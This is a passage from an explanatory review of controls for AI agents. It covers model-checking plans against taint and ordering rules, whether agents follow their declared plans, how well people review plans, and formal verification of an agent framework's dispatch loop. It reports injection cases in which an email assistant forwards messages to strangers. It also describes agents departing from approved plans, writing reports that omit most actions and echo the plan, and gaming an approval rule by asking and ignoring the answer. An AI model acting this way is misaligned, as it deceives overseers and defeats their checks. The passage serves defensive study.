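         recipient_tainted            = TRUE
```

The wording of such rules matters because requiring a trusted recipient is different from forbidding a tainted one. The paper counts a recipient as trusted only if it has the label "trusted", and as tainted only if it has the label "untrusted" or "qllm". An address labelled "user" is neither, so the first kind of rule would reject it and the second would allow it.

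### Repairing a rejected plan

If a plan fails, CaMeLoT explains the counterexample to the privileged model in plain English, including which rule the plan broke, along which path and roughly where, and asks for a new version. This repeats until a plan passes or CaMeLoT reaches its repair limit. No tool has run yet, so the feedback contains no text from emails or chat messages, and an attacker who controls only those cannot influence the second plan any more than the first.

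In Bob's case, a successful repair would need another source for the address, perhaps a staff directory that the policy trusts. If there isn't one, rewriting the plan won't help, because the employee has asked for something the rule forbids.

Nikolaou and colleagues report no success rate for repair. The nearest evidence comes from *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used counterexamples to repair protocols for several agents working at once. A language model wrote each protocol, and a model checker searched it for problems such as deadlock, in which agents wait for one another forever. Of 48 tasks, 30 passed at the first attempt and none needed more than four repairs. The largest search covered 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

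That is encouraging, but the two systems repair different kinds of error. Xia and colleagues fixed errors in timing and order, which a model can often correct by rearranging steps, but fixing a taint violation may require information that the agent doesn't have. CaMeLoT has an advantage after verification because the interpreter executes the same plan that the checker approved. TraceFix instead puts its verified protocol into the agents' prompts, and its runtime monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps. Even with that monitor, 8.8% of runs ended in deadlock because agents departed from the order.

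### How much of CaMeL can move before execution

Nikolaou and colleagues tried to rewrite CaMeL's policies in CTL to find out how many of its runtime checks they could perform in advance. They used the policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in simulated chat, banking, travel and office settings. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of the 28 policies on the trustworthiness of data passed to tools with side effects. The other six depend on facts that don't exist at planning time, such as who has access to a shared file when the agent sends it.

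The labels on tool outputs were harder to reproduce. CaMeLoT fully matched CaMeL's trust labels for 24 of 46 tools and partly matched them for the other 22. For example, CaMeL labels a calendar event's description as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, but a checker cannot determine the author before the event is fetched. CaMeLoT therefore marks all such uncertain values as tainted.

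The researchers then ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 user tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as the planner. They turned plan repair off, except for one attempt where the code contained an operation CaMeLoT could not handle. A "pass" means the system allowed the plan and the plan did the task. A "fail" means the system allowed the plan but the plan did something else.

| Outcome | Slack | Banking | Travel | Workspace | Total |
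|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 6 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 42 |
| Both failed | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Both blocked | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks, excluding the 22 that failed under both. Most of the 16 disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan based on information available only at run time, such as who could read a file.

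This experiment contained no prompt injections, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the static rules would stop. It does show a drawback of strict rules, since the 17 plans that both systems blocked came from requests that the benchmark treats as legitimate. In actual use, a plan has to get past CaMeLoT and then CaMeL. If the results carried over, 42 tasks would succeed, against 49 for CaMeL alone, although repair might recover some of the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, since it often means one more round of planning, while a violation found at run time wastes every call made up to that point.

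### An agent in a security operations centre

The next experiment tested rules that CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express. Its setting was a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts from a company's network. The researchers wrote a safe plan by hand, with one tool call per step:

1. Fetch the latest high-severity alert.
2. Look up the reputation of its sender.
3. Scan its attachments.
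4. Confirm which host (computer) is affected.
5. Open an incident ticket.
6. Ask the incident response team, which must approve drastic action, for its approval (`request_ir_approval`).
7. Cut the host off from the network (`isolate_host`).
8. Mark the incident as resolved.

They then wrote seven rules and, for each, an unsafe variant of the plan that broke it:

| Rule | Formula (names shortened) | What the unsafe plan did |
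|---|---|---|
| Confirm the host before isolating it | **A**[¬isolate **U** confirm_called] | Isolated it before confirming |
| Ask for approval before strong action | **AG**((isolate ∨ block ∨ disable) ⇒ approval_requested) | Isolated it without asking |
| Isolation must happen | **AF** isolate | Never isolated it |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | **AG**(create ⇒ **AF**(resolve ∨ escalate)) | Left the ticket open |
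| Don't isolate straight after scanning | **AG**(scan ⇒ **AX** ¬isolate) | Isolated it in the next step |
| Open a ticket before strong action | **AG**((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) ⇒ ticket_created) | Acted without a ticket |
| Don't block an untrusted IP address | **AG**(block ⇒ ¬ip_tainted) | Blocked an address taken from model output |

CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and caught all seven unsafe ones. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint caught just the plan with the untrusted IP address. The researchers acknowledge that they expected this result because they designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The result shows that the formulas work on these plans, but not how often such violations occur or how CaMeL compares on typical policies.

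They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans from requests intended to produce bad plans. In one request, an analyst says that a colleague has phoned with a suspicion and that time is short, and tells the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four such tests, while CaMeL caught none. A rule that applies whatever the user asks for is well suited to these cases, where the danger comes from a hurried employee rather than an attacker.

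Some of the formulas are weaker than their descriptions. For example, the approval rule checks only that the plan has *requested* approval. The safe plan ignores the result of `request_ir_approval` and isolates the computer in the next step. This is harmless if the tool stops the plan when the team says no, but if the tool only returns "denied", the verified plan still isolates the computer. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave tool preconditions and postconditions to future work. A model that has to repair its plan could satisfy the approval rule by adding a request and ignoring the answer.

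Other formulas are too strong. Suppose an analyst wants the agent to confirm and isolate a computer only if it is important. A correct plan has a branch that does neither. That branch breaks both the rule that isolation must happen and the first rule, because **A**[*p* **U** *q*] requires *q* to occur on every path. The policy's author could fix the first rule by writing **AG**(isolate ⇒ confirm_called), which requires confirmation only if the agent isolates the computer. The isolation rule is harder to fix, because the model does not record whether the computer is important.

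### What the model leaves out

Because CaMeLoT simplifies the plan, its model contains every order of steps that the real plan can follow, plus some that it cannot. The check may therefore report a safety violation that cannot happen. But if no path in the model breaks an **AG** rule about the order of calls, no execution does either, provided that CaMeLoT has translated the plan correctly.

The extra paths cause false alarms. For example, this plan always confirms a computer before isolating it:

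```
if important:
    confirm_host(host)
...
if important:
    isolate_host(host)
```

Since CaMeLoT ignores the conditions, its model includes a path that skips the first block and enters the second, and the checker rejects the plan.

The extra paths have the opposite effect on **EF** rules, which require something to be possible. CaMeLoT can approve a plan that breaks such a rule, because a path that exists only in the model is enough to satisfy the rule. For example, a plan with `update_password` inside a condition that can never be true would pass a rule requiring that a password update remain possible.

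Loops create a problem for rules that use "eventually". A plan might open a ticket, examine each attachment in a loop and then resolve the ticket. In the model, the loop can always repeat, so one path stays in it forever and never resolves the ticket. Taken literally, **AF** resolve is false and the checker should reject a good plan. **AF** done, which Nikolaou and colleagues list as their rule for termination, would fail for any plan with a loop like this.

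The standard remedy in model checking is a fairness constraint. In nuXmv, as Bozzano and colleagues explain, an engineer can declare a condition that must be true infinitely often, and the checker ignores all paths where it isn't. Once a plan has finished, the model can stay in its final state forever, so requiring that state infinitely often would exclude the endless loop. The assumption is reasonable for a Python `for` loop over a finite list, as long as every tool call returns. But the constraint would build termination into the check, so **AF** done would be true automatically and would no longer test anything.

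The CaMeLoT paper mentions no fairness constraint. Its safe security plan has no loops or branches, so that experiment doesn't show how the liveness rules work on a plan with a loop. Even with a fairness constraint, a rule that isolation must eventually happen would fail if the isolation call were inside a loop over a list of infected computers, because the loop might run zero times.

The tested plans were also short. The safe security plan makes eight tool calls. Dantas and colleagues note that plans for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, may involve hundreds of actions, and they found no study that had model-checked agent plans of that size.

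### Rules taken from the user's request

A plan can satisfy every security policy and still not do what the user asked. CaMeLoT therefore has an optional stage in which a language model uses the request to propose obligations from a fixed list of types, such as "*b* only after *a*", "*a* requires an eventual *b*" or "no side effects except these". Ordinary code rejects any obligation that names an unknown tool or has the wrong form, and translates the rest into CTL.

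In a banking task, for example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and then change the password if any look suspicious. The model proposes that the first action "enables" the second, which becomes

**AG**(call_get_most_recent_transactions ⇒ **EF** call_update_password)

The rule requires that the plan still be able to change the password after checking the transactions. It rejects a plan that checks the transactions but has no step for changing the password. It does not reject a plan that changes the password every time, even if the transactions look innocent, because the rule no longer includes the word "suspicious".

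Nikolaou and colleagues say that a linear temporal logic, which considers one path at a time, would have been enough for the examples in their paper. This rule is an exception because it requires that an option stay open, which a logic without **E** cannot express.

Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the right set of required side effects in 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, or 88 if we count actions it correctly treated as conditional. In the other nine, the extracted rules would require the wrong actions or omit the right ones. Every obligation it proposed was well formed, but that does not guarantee that the obligations match the request.

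The researchers also had four models write CTL directly and counted the tasks for which every formula was valid and used only known names:

| Method | Tasks with no invalid formula (of 97) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed obligations | 97 |

Restricting the model to typed obligations would help a weak model a lot, but it prevented only one invalid formula from Haiku. A better reason to use typed obligations may be that a person can read "*b* only after *a*" more easily than a nested formula. This comparison did not test whether the formulas captured what the users meant.

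In a final test, the researchers wrote 20 cases, each with one correct plan and one violating plan, and extracted the rules automatically. The rules accepted all 20 correct plans, blocked all 20 violations and agreed with handwritten formulas every time. Because each case had only one hand-picked violation, the test shows only that extraction can work from end to end.

### Is Python the wrong language?

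Meijer rejected Python for agent plans, and Tallam and Miller (2025) raise similar objections to CaMeL itself. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, they argue that Python's dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (code that inspects or alters a program while it runs) make static analysis difficult. They propose a small purpose-built language with bounded loops, simple function calls and capability labels in its types. Their paper is a short preprint from a security company and cites the wrong paper for CaMeL, but their argument does not depend on the references.

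CaMeL avoids much of the difficulty by supporting so little of Python, but CaMeLoT still cannot handle code that modifies a list in place, which is common in Python. Exceptions are a more serious problem for liveness rules, because none of the four region types represents a tool call that fails with an error. If `isolate_host` raises an error and the plan stops there, the ticket stays open, even though nuXmv has proved that the plan resolves it. Tallam and Miller also describe a loop that sends one harmless request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number. CaMeLoT's model allows any loop to run any number of times, so it cannot distinguish this loop from others.

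The restrictions also limit what a plan can express. CaMeL's Python has no user-defined or recursive functions. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, argue that if plans could include such functions, checking them precisely in advance would take time exponential in the program's size in the worst case. Their system, TACIT, has the agent write Scala, whose compiler can track what each piece of code has permission to do. Secret data arrives in a sealed wrapper, and the agent can process it only with functions that have no permission to write files, use the network or print. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule before it runs. In 131 trials with each of two models, including requests that openly asked for secrets, no secret appeared in the agent's output.

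Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT, in which agents write Scala, with CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. They describe the proportion of completed tasks as comparable, but individual scores differ widely. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1%. Both systems blocked nearly every attack.

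A type system of this kind could also close the gap in the approval rule. If `isolate_host` required a permission that only the incident response team could grant, the compiler would reject any plan that tried to isolate a computer without that permission, even if the plan had asked for it. This wouldn't work for the ticket rule, because leaving a ticket open requires no permission. To catch this violation before the plan runs, a checker has to follow every path to its end, as CaMeLoT does.

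## Whether agents follow their declared plans and people catch bad ones

The owner of the email assistant might want to see its plan before it opens her mailbox. The assistant writes "list today's messages, read each one, write a summary", she approves, and the usual agent loop starts. Her approval is evidence about what the assistant will do only if it follows that plan and she would have noticed a bad one. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that neither holds reliably.

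CaMeL ensures that the actions match the plan, because its interpreter can run only the plan. In many other agents, the plan is just text in the prompt, and nothing stops the model from doing something else.

### Plans that agents declare

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents departed from the plans they declared. They tested three open-weight models under three conditions on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). In the first condition, the model acted step by step with no declared plan. In the second (Plan+ReAct), it wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of the same step-by-step loop. In the third (planning-as-routing), it chose a type of plan, and a program built for that type controlled the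 execution.

For Plan+ReAct, a rule-based matcher compared each plan with the trace. It ignored any part of the plan that described no action, and counted the plan as preserved only if every remaining step matched an action in the trace, in the planned order. The agent could take any number of extra actions in between.

| Plans preserved under Plan+ReAct | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
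|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The 22–45% range in the paper's abstract for the first three benchmarks excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The paper's WebArena figures are also inconsistent, with 66–69% in the text and the lower figures above in the full results.

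Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld they preserved 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and at most about 1% of those with eight to ten. Part of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. An agent that kept each step independently with probability 0.77 would preserve about 31% of plans averaging 4.5 steps, 18% of those averaging 6.5 and 10% of those averaging nine. Qwen's results on Mind2Web are close to these, at 31.5%, 17.9% and 8.6%. The ALFWorld results fall faster, so agents there probably also kept a smaller share of the steps in long plans.

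Some departures are legitimate. Most of DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans were "sequential", meaning the agent could revise later steps as it learned more. But the agents also departed from most "predefined" plans, which are supposed to stay fixed. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, DeepSeek and Qwen preserved only 26–30% of these.

### Two pillows and a sofa

A preserved plan can describe only loosely what an agent did. In one published trace, for example, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa and planned to fetch them one at a time.

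| Planned step | Actions that could match it |
|---|---|
| Look around for a pillow | Go to the sofa, then to the armchair |
| Go to it and take it | Take pillow 1 from the armchair |
| Put it on the sofa | Go to the sofa, put pillow 1 on it |
| Look around for the second pillow | Go to the armchair |
| Go to it and take it | Take pillow 2 from the armchair |
| Put it on the sofa | Go to the sofa, move pillow 2 to it |

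The table leaves out three of the agent's twelve actions. Right after taking pillow 1, the agent tried to take pillow 2, which the plan reserved for later. It then checked what it was carrying, and at the sofa it issued a second command to move pillow 1 there. The first attempt to take pillow 2 apparently failed, since the agent took it on its second trip.

The paper gives no verdict for this trace. The matches come in the right order, so the matcher could count the plan as preserved despite the early grab. A stricter judge could object that the agent never looked for the second pillow, because it already knew where the pillow was. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld traces agreed on only 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The matcher agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31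 and 0.34), so the preservation rates are rough.

An extra grab at a pillow does no harm, but the same rule would also allow a harmful extra step by the email assistant. If the assistant listed the messages, read two, forwarded both to a stranger, read the other two and wrote the summary, every planned step would have a match in the right order. The matcher would count the plan as preserved, even though the plan the owner approved had no `send_message` call. An agent can also fail the test without doing anything dangerous, because skipping a single unnecessary step is enough to fail.

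### Plans that developers supply

Developers often write the plan themselves and put it in the agent's standing instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a software repair framework, with four models. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

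Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- coverage, the share of planned phases that occur at all
- order, the share that first occur in the right relative order
- fidelity, the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that are in the plan, in the trace or in both.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. An agent that navigates, patches and stops scores 2/4 for coverage, 2/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63.

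Unlike the matcher, this score penalises unplanned actions, though only lightly. If an agent completes all four phases in order and then opens an unplanned pull request (a proposal to merge its code), it scores 4/5 for fidelity and 0.93 overall. That may be reasonable in a study of how well agents work, but someone checking whether the agent did anything unapproved needs to see the pull request itself.

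The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely went outside the plan but often omitted or reordered phases. Compliance averaged 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect several causes, including habits from training and a prompt so full of error messages and file contents that the plan loses its influence.

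Agents still fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, so they follow plans closely enough for a bad one to hurt their performance.

### Putting software in charge of the plan

Reminders only make compliance more likely. In planning-as-routing, the model chooses one of four types of plan, and ordinary code passes the task to a matching program, called an executor:

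- The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps.
- The sequential executor revises the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- The search executor tries several candidate plans, and a language model acting as judge picks the best result.

Oota and colleagues applied one executor at a time to every task in a benchmark and reported the one that did best. With that executor, DeepSeek's success rate was 0.92 on ALFWorld, up from 0.48 under Plan+ReAct, and 0.44 on SWE-bench, up from 0.36. When DeepSeek chose the type of plan itself, it scored 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.42 on SWE-bench. No model was reliably better at choosing plan types for individual tasks than a policy that picked them at random in the same proportions as the model did.

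The largest gain came on ALFWorld from a search executor, which ran about three candidate plans per task and reset the simulation before each one. The extra attempts don't explain most of the gain, because giving the plain step-by-step agent three attempts and the same judge raised its score only from 0.44 to 0.53. But search would be unsuitable for email, because an assistant can't reset a mailbox between attempts and would send every reply it tried.

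The predefined executor, which is closest to the designs of Meijer and CaMeL, helped DeepSeek much less. Success rose from 0.48 to 0.56 on ALFWorld and from 0.36 to 0.37 on SWE-bench. Fixing the plan in advance makes checking easier, but these results suggest it loses much of the benefit of good execution.

Controlling the order of steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them, either. Under the predefined executor, agents completed their whole plan in 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks. On SWE-bench, where each run had a budget of 24 interactions, DeepSeek completed the whole plan in only 1% of tasks but fixed 37% of the bugs. Someone who read those plans in advance would have had a poor idea of the work that produced the fixes. The executor also lets the model decide which commands carry out a step such as "clean mug". CaMeL's plan specifies the tool calls themselves, which leaves much less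 to decide.

### Can anyone recognise a good plan?

A person's approval of a plan means little unless good plans look different from bad ones. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, using only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The grades correlated only weakly with success, between −0.06 and 0.18 for individual tasks. DeepSeek's sequential plans got the highest average grade, 2.84, but succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Most averages were close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, but a reviewer who grades nearly every plan highly isn't much help in catching bad ones.

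In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people online to supervise an assistant, built on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, through six simulated everyday tasks. They analysed the results of 248, after excluding four outliers and those who failed attention checks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with flawed ones. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the assistant proposed it, some could do both and some neither.

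They asked every participant whether carrying out the plan could produce the correct outcome. About half of the participants could not edit the plans, so everyone in that half judged the same six. Their rates of trust follow from the published scores:

| Task | Plan | Trusted it: could change nothing | Trusted it: could correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 80% |
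| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 89% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 97% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 97% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 84% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 81% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate which plans were sound.

Participants missed a flaw in the plan for the currency task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in a single step. Each step became one action, so the assistant carried out only one of the transactions, and it failed every time participants couldn't edit the plan. The tutorial had explained that each step allowed only one action. But the plan was neatly numbered and covered the whole request, and He and colleagues suggest that this kind of plausibility misled people. One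 participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The labels "flawed" and "correct" make the participants' mistakes look somewhat worse than they were. Without human involvement, the assistant completed the credit card task 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so trusting that plan was not foolish. It completed the Japan trip task only 6% of the time with a correct plan, because it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even someone who judged plans perfectly would have wrongly expected that task to go well.

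### When people change the plan

People improved some plans by editing them, which raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But on the three tasks where the plans were already correct, editing lowered their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not correct the actions.

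Correcting actions during execution was more useful than correcting the plan, at least for the trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23%. A wrong itinerary on the screen is easier to spot than a plan step that might lead to one. But overall, the assistant completed 54% of tasks without participants' involvement and 56% when they were involved in both planning and execution, which was not a statistically significant difference. Involvement also made the work more demanding and participants less confident. Those who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at telling when execution had gone wrong.

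GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the study appeared, and current models write better plans. Reviewers would have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones might be harder to see. The participants were paid crowd workers with none of their own money at stake, so people managing their own bank accounts might read more carefully. However, the flaws were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who had manipulated the assistant would have reason to make a bad plan look good.

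People are still worth consulting, because only the user knows what she wanted. A checker can reject a plan that sends mail outside the company, but it can't detect that Michelle meant the other Anna or no longer wants the meeting. A few of the participants in He and colleagues' study did repair the currency plan, and no general security policy would have required two transactions. The practical problem is to ask people questions they can answer well.

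### Giving users a model checker

People can review the rules for a plan and leave software to write and check the plan. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is a planning tool for everyday users that works this way. GPT-4 writes a plan from the user's request, and a rule translator, also built on a language model, extracts the rules the plan must obey. The translator turns each rule into temporal logic and then back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and sets a slider for how strictly each one applies. The PRISM model checker then tests the plan and reports any broken rules to the user and to GPT-4, which tries again, for up to three rounds.

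Lee and colleagues had twelve people use the full system and versions with parts removed, and found that the full system improved perceived quality, ease of use and satisfaction. These ratings come from a small group and don't measure how many bad plans the users caught. In a study by He and colleagues, participants also felt positive about their assistant, but they trusted its good and bad plans equally.

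VeriPlan's users have to rely on translations they can't easily check. One of the paper's sample rules is that the children will have playtime after someone picks them up from school. The corresponding formulas are

**G**(**F** pickup) and **G**(**F** playtime)

where **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". They require pickups and playtimes to keep happening but say nothing about which comes first. If the translator turned these formulas back into the original English sentence, the user would tick a correct rule while the checker enforced a different one.

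The sliders create another risk, which the paper's walkthrough illustrates. A counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a therapy room, one at a time. The second relative can't be alone with either of the others. The counsellor marks every rule as strict, partly because hospital protocol requires it. GPT-4 fails several times, so she lowers one rule to 50%, reasoning that she could perhaps take two people at once.

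She didn't need to. This is the old puzzle of the fox, the goose and the grain, and it has a solution that keeps every rule:

1. Take the second relative across and return alone.
2. Take the first across and bring the second back.
3. Leave the second in the waiting room, take the third across and return alone.
4. Take the second across again.

The counsellor can learn from a model checker that a particular plan breaks a rule, but repeated failures by GPT-4 don't prove that the rules are impossible to satisfy. A conventional planning program, which searches for a sequence of steps that meets the rules, could have found one here. The slider gave her an easier option, weakening a safety rule until a plan passed. VeriPlan also checks only a sample of the rules, and less strict rules are less likely to be included, so a plan can pass without being tested against all of them.

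### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission during a task, either as well as showing a plan at the start or instead of it. As these requests accumulate, people tend to approve them with less and less attention, which is called approval fatigue. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, or about 65 per session that had any. A developer who had to approve each call would face that many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

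There is less evidence on whether people stay attentive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged during a task and overlooked details in the assistant's output. They also cite interviews with 17 developers who described spot checks rather than full review. Both studies are small, and they concern how people read an agent's work rather than how often they click "approve". Still, a similar decline in attention to approval requests would make the sixtieth request less of a safeguard than the first.

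Agents could ask for approval less often, but harmful actions outside the list of those that need approval would then run without review. Only 1,148 of the tool calls, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting shared code history. If the agents had asked only about those, a developer would have seen about one request every five sessions, which is rare enough to read properly. But the pattern covers forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes, so it would probably have missed the Perl command that blanked Meijer's file. For the email assistant, the list would have to include `send_message` and every other tool that can pass data to someone else.

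Another remedy, suggested by He and colleagues, is to display the predicted action beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, the user would then have seen one transaction next to a sentence that described two. The display would also have exposed the `*.txt` deletion in Meijer's example. He and colleagues also suggest a trial run in simulation, after which the user decides whether to change the plan or step in during execution. This would suit the trip to Japan, where the mistake appeared only when the assistant chose an itinerary. But the simulation must be realistic, and the assistant may behave differently when the real mailbox contains different messages.

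Finally, designers can let people change the plan after execution has begun. Participants who noticed during execution that the currency transaction was missing could not add a step. However, a changed plan needs another check, and by then the agent may have read text written by an attacker.

Agents usually finish by reporting their work, and a busy owner may check that report only against the plan she approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could recover about a fifth of the action log, even though it only had to name broad types of action, such as "read" or "write". Summaries should leave things out, so brevity alone is not a fault. More worryingly, although the reports were in general no closer to the plan than to the actual work, they grew closer to the plan as the agent departed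 further from it. Comparing the report with the plan is therefore least likely to reveal large departures.

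## Verifying the software framework around the model

A framework that blocks mail to strangers protects the email assistant's owner even if the model departs from its plan and she approved the plan without reading it. But the framework is a program and may have a bug that lets some messages through. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) describe how to prove that a framework enforces its rules whatever the model outputs. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification (theorem proving) of an agent framework.

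They compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if active control fails. The rods work whatever caused the failure, and the proof likewise requires no assumptions about the language model. By contrast, *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check an agent's workflow, and its proofs depend on the model doing each step correctly.

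### PocketFlow as a graph of steps

The framework they verified is PocketFlow, which the Pocket Flow documentation describes as 100 lines long. A developer writes each step as a node in a graph and connects the nodes with labelled edges. When a node finishes, it returns a short piece of text, and the framework follows the edge with that label. An expense-approval example, from documentation hosted under the name minillmflow, has a review node with three outgoing edges:

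| `review` returns | What happens next |
|---|---|
| "approved" | Pay the expense, then finish |
| "needs_revision" | Revise the report, then review it again |
| "rejected" | Finish |

In an agent, the language model's output can determine the label a node returns. The agent in Pocket Flow's *Chapter 3* prompts the model to choose between searching for more information and answering the question, and the node returns "search" or "answer" to match.

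The code that picks the next node is called the dispatch loop, and this is the part that Moon and Varshney verified. In their version, the model's output must become a value of a type called `Action`, which has only four variants, before the loop will process it. The loop then enforces three rules:

- The agent may read only files in a configured workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
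- It may take only a limited number of steps.

The verified loop is written in Dafny, whose compiler translates it into Python. The proof therefore doesn't cover the handwritten loop in the ordinary PocketFlow package.

### A model that can output anything

A Dafny programmer writes code together with statements of what it must guarantee, and Dafny tries to prove those statements before the code runs. Moon and Varshney represent the language model as a method with no body:

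```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(...) returns (action: Action)
```

Dafny has no instructions to analyse, so a proof about the rest of the program can rely only on the method returning a value of type `Action`, and must hold for every such value. Verification researchers call this technique "havoc".

To see how it enters a proof, take the rule about reading files, and suppose the email assistant's messages are in the folder `/srv/mail`. The specification keeps a list, `read_paths`, of every file the agent has read so far, and requires that

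for every path *p* in `read_paths`, StartsWith(*p*, workspace_root)

where the workspace root is `/srv/mail`. Dafny has to establish that this is true at the start and that no step can make it false. At the start the list is empty, so the rule is true. For the second part, assume that the rule is true now and that the model returns an arbitrary action. There are three cases:

1. The action is a request to read a path that starts with `/srv/mail`. The framework allows the read and adds the path to the list. The old paths satisfy the rule by assumption, and the new one satisfies it because the framework has just checked.
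2. The action is a request to read some other path. The framework refuses, and the list stays the same.
3. The action is anything else. The list again stays the same.

The rule is therefore true after every step, however long the agent runs. If the programmer had forgotten the check, the framework would add paths such as `/etc/passwd` to the list, and the proof would fail.

### The theorem

The full proof uses two state machines. The abstract one describes what the framework may do, and the concrete one describes how the dispatch loop works. In both, an action *a* takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′ and produces an event *e*, such as a file read. If the framework rejects the action, *e* is an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that every step must satisfy.

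The theorem has two premises. The first is that the abstract machine satisfies its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions. The second, called refinement, is that the two machines start in matching states and that each concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step must satisfy its own.

Every step of the concrete machine therefore obeys the policy. Any run of the concrete machine can be replayed in the abstract one, because refinement guarantees a matching abstract step for each concrete step. The first premise guarantees that the abstract step is safe, and refinement then implies that the concrete step is safe too.

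Because the theorem holds for any sequence of actions, it covers a model that remembers everything and spreads an attack over hundreds of calls. The framework still tests each action while the agent runs, as other runtime monitors do. The proof adds a guarantee that no sequence of actions gets past the test in the modelled loop.

### What the proof took to produce

Moon and Varshney automated much of the specialist work behind the proof. In their pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification and proof, and Dafny checks them. They ran the pipeline four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny verified every path through the two graphs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The proof has six Dafny modules,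 but the paper does not give its length in lines, the human effort involved or the effect on the agent's speed.

Letting a language model write the specification adds the risk that the specification will be trivially true. The pipeline uses an "information barrier" to guard against this. The step that writes the safety property is given the interface and a template for the property but not the framework's code, so it can't restate what the code does. The pipeline also makes two broken versions of each proof, one with most of its central assumption removed and one with a plausible modelling error added. Dafny must reject both before the pipeline verifies the real proof.

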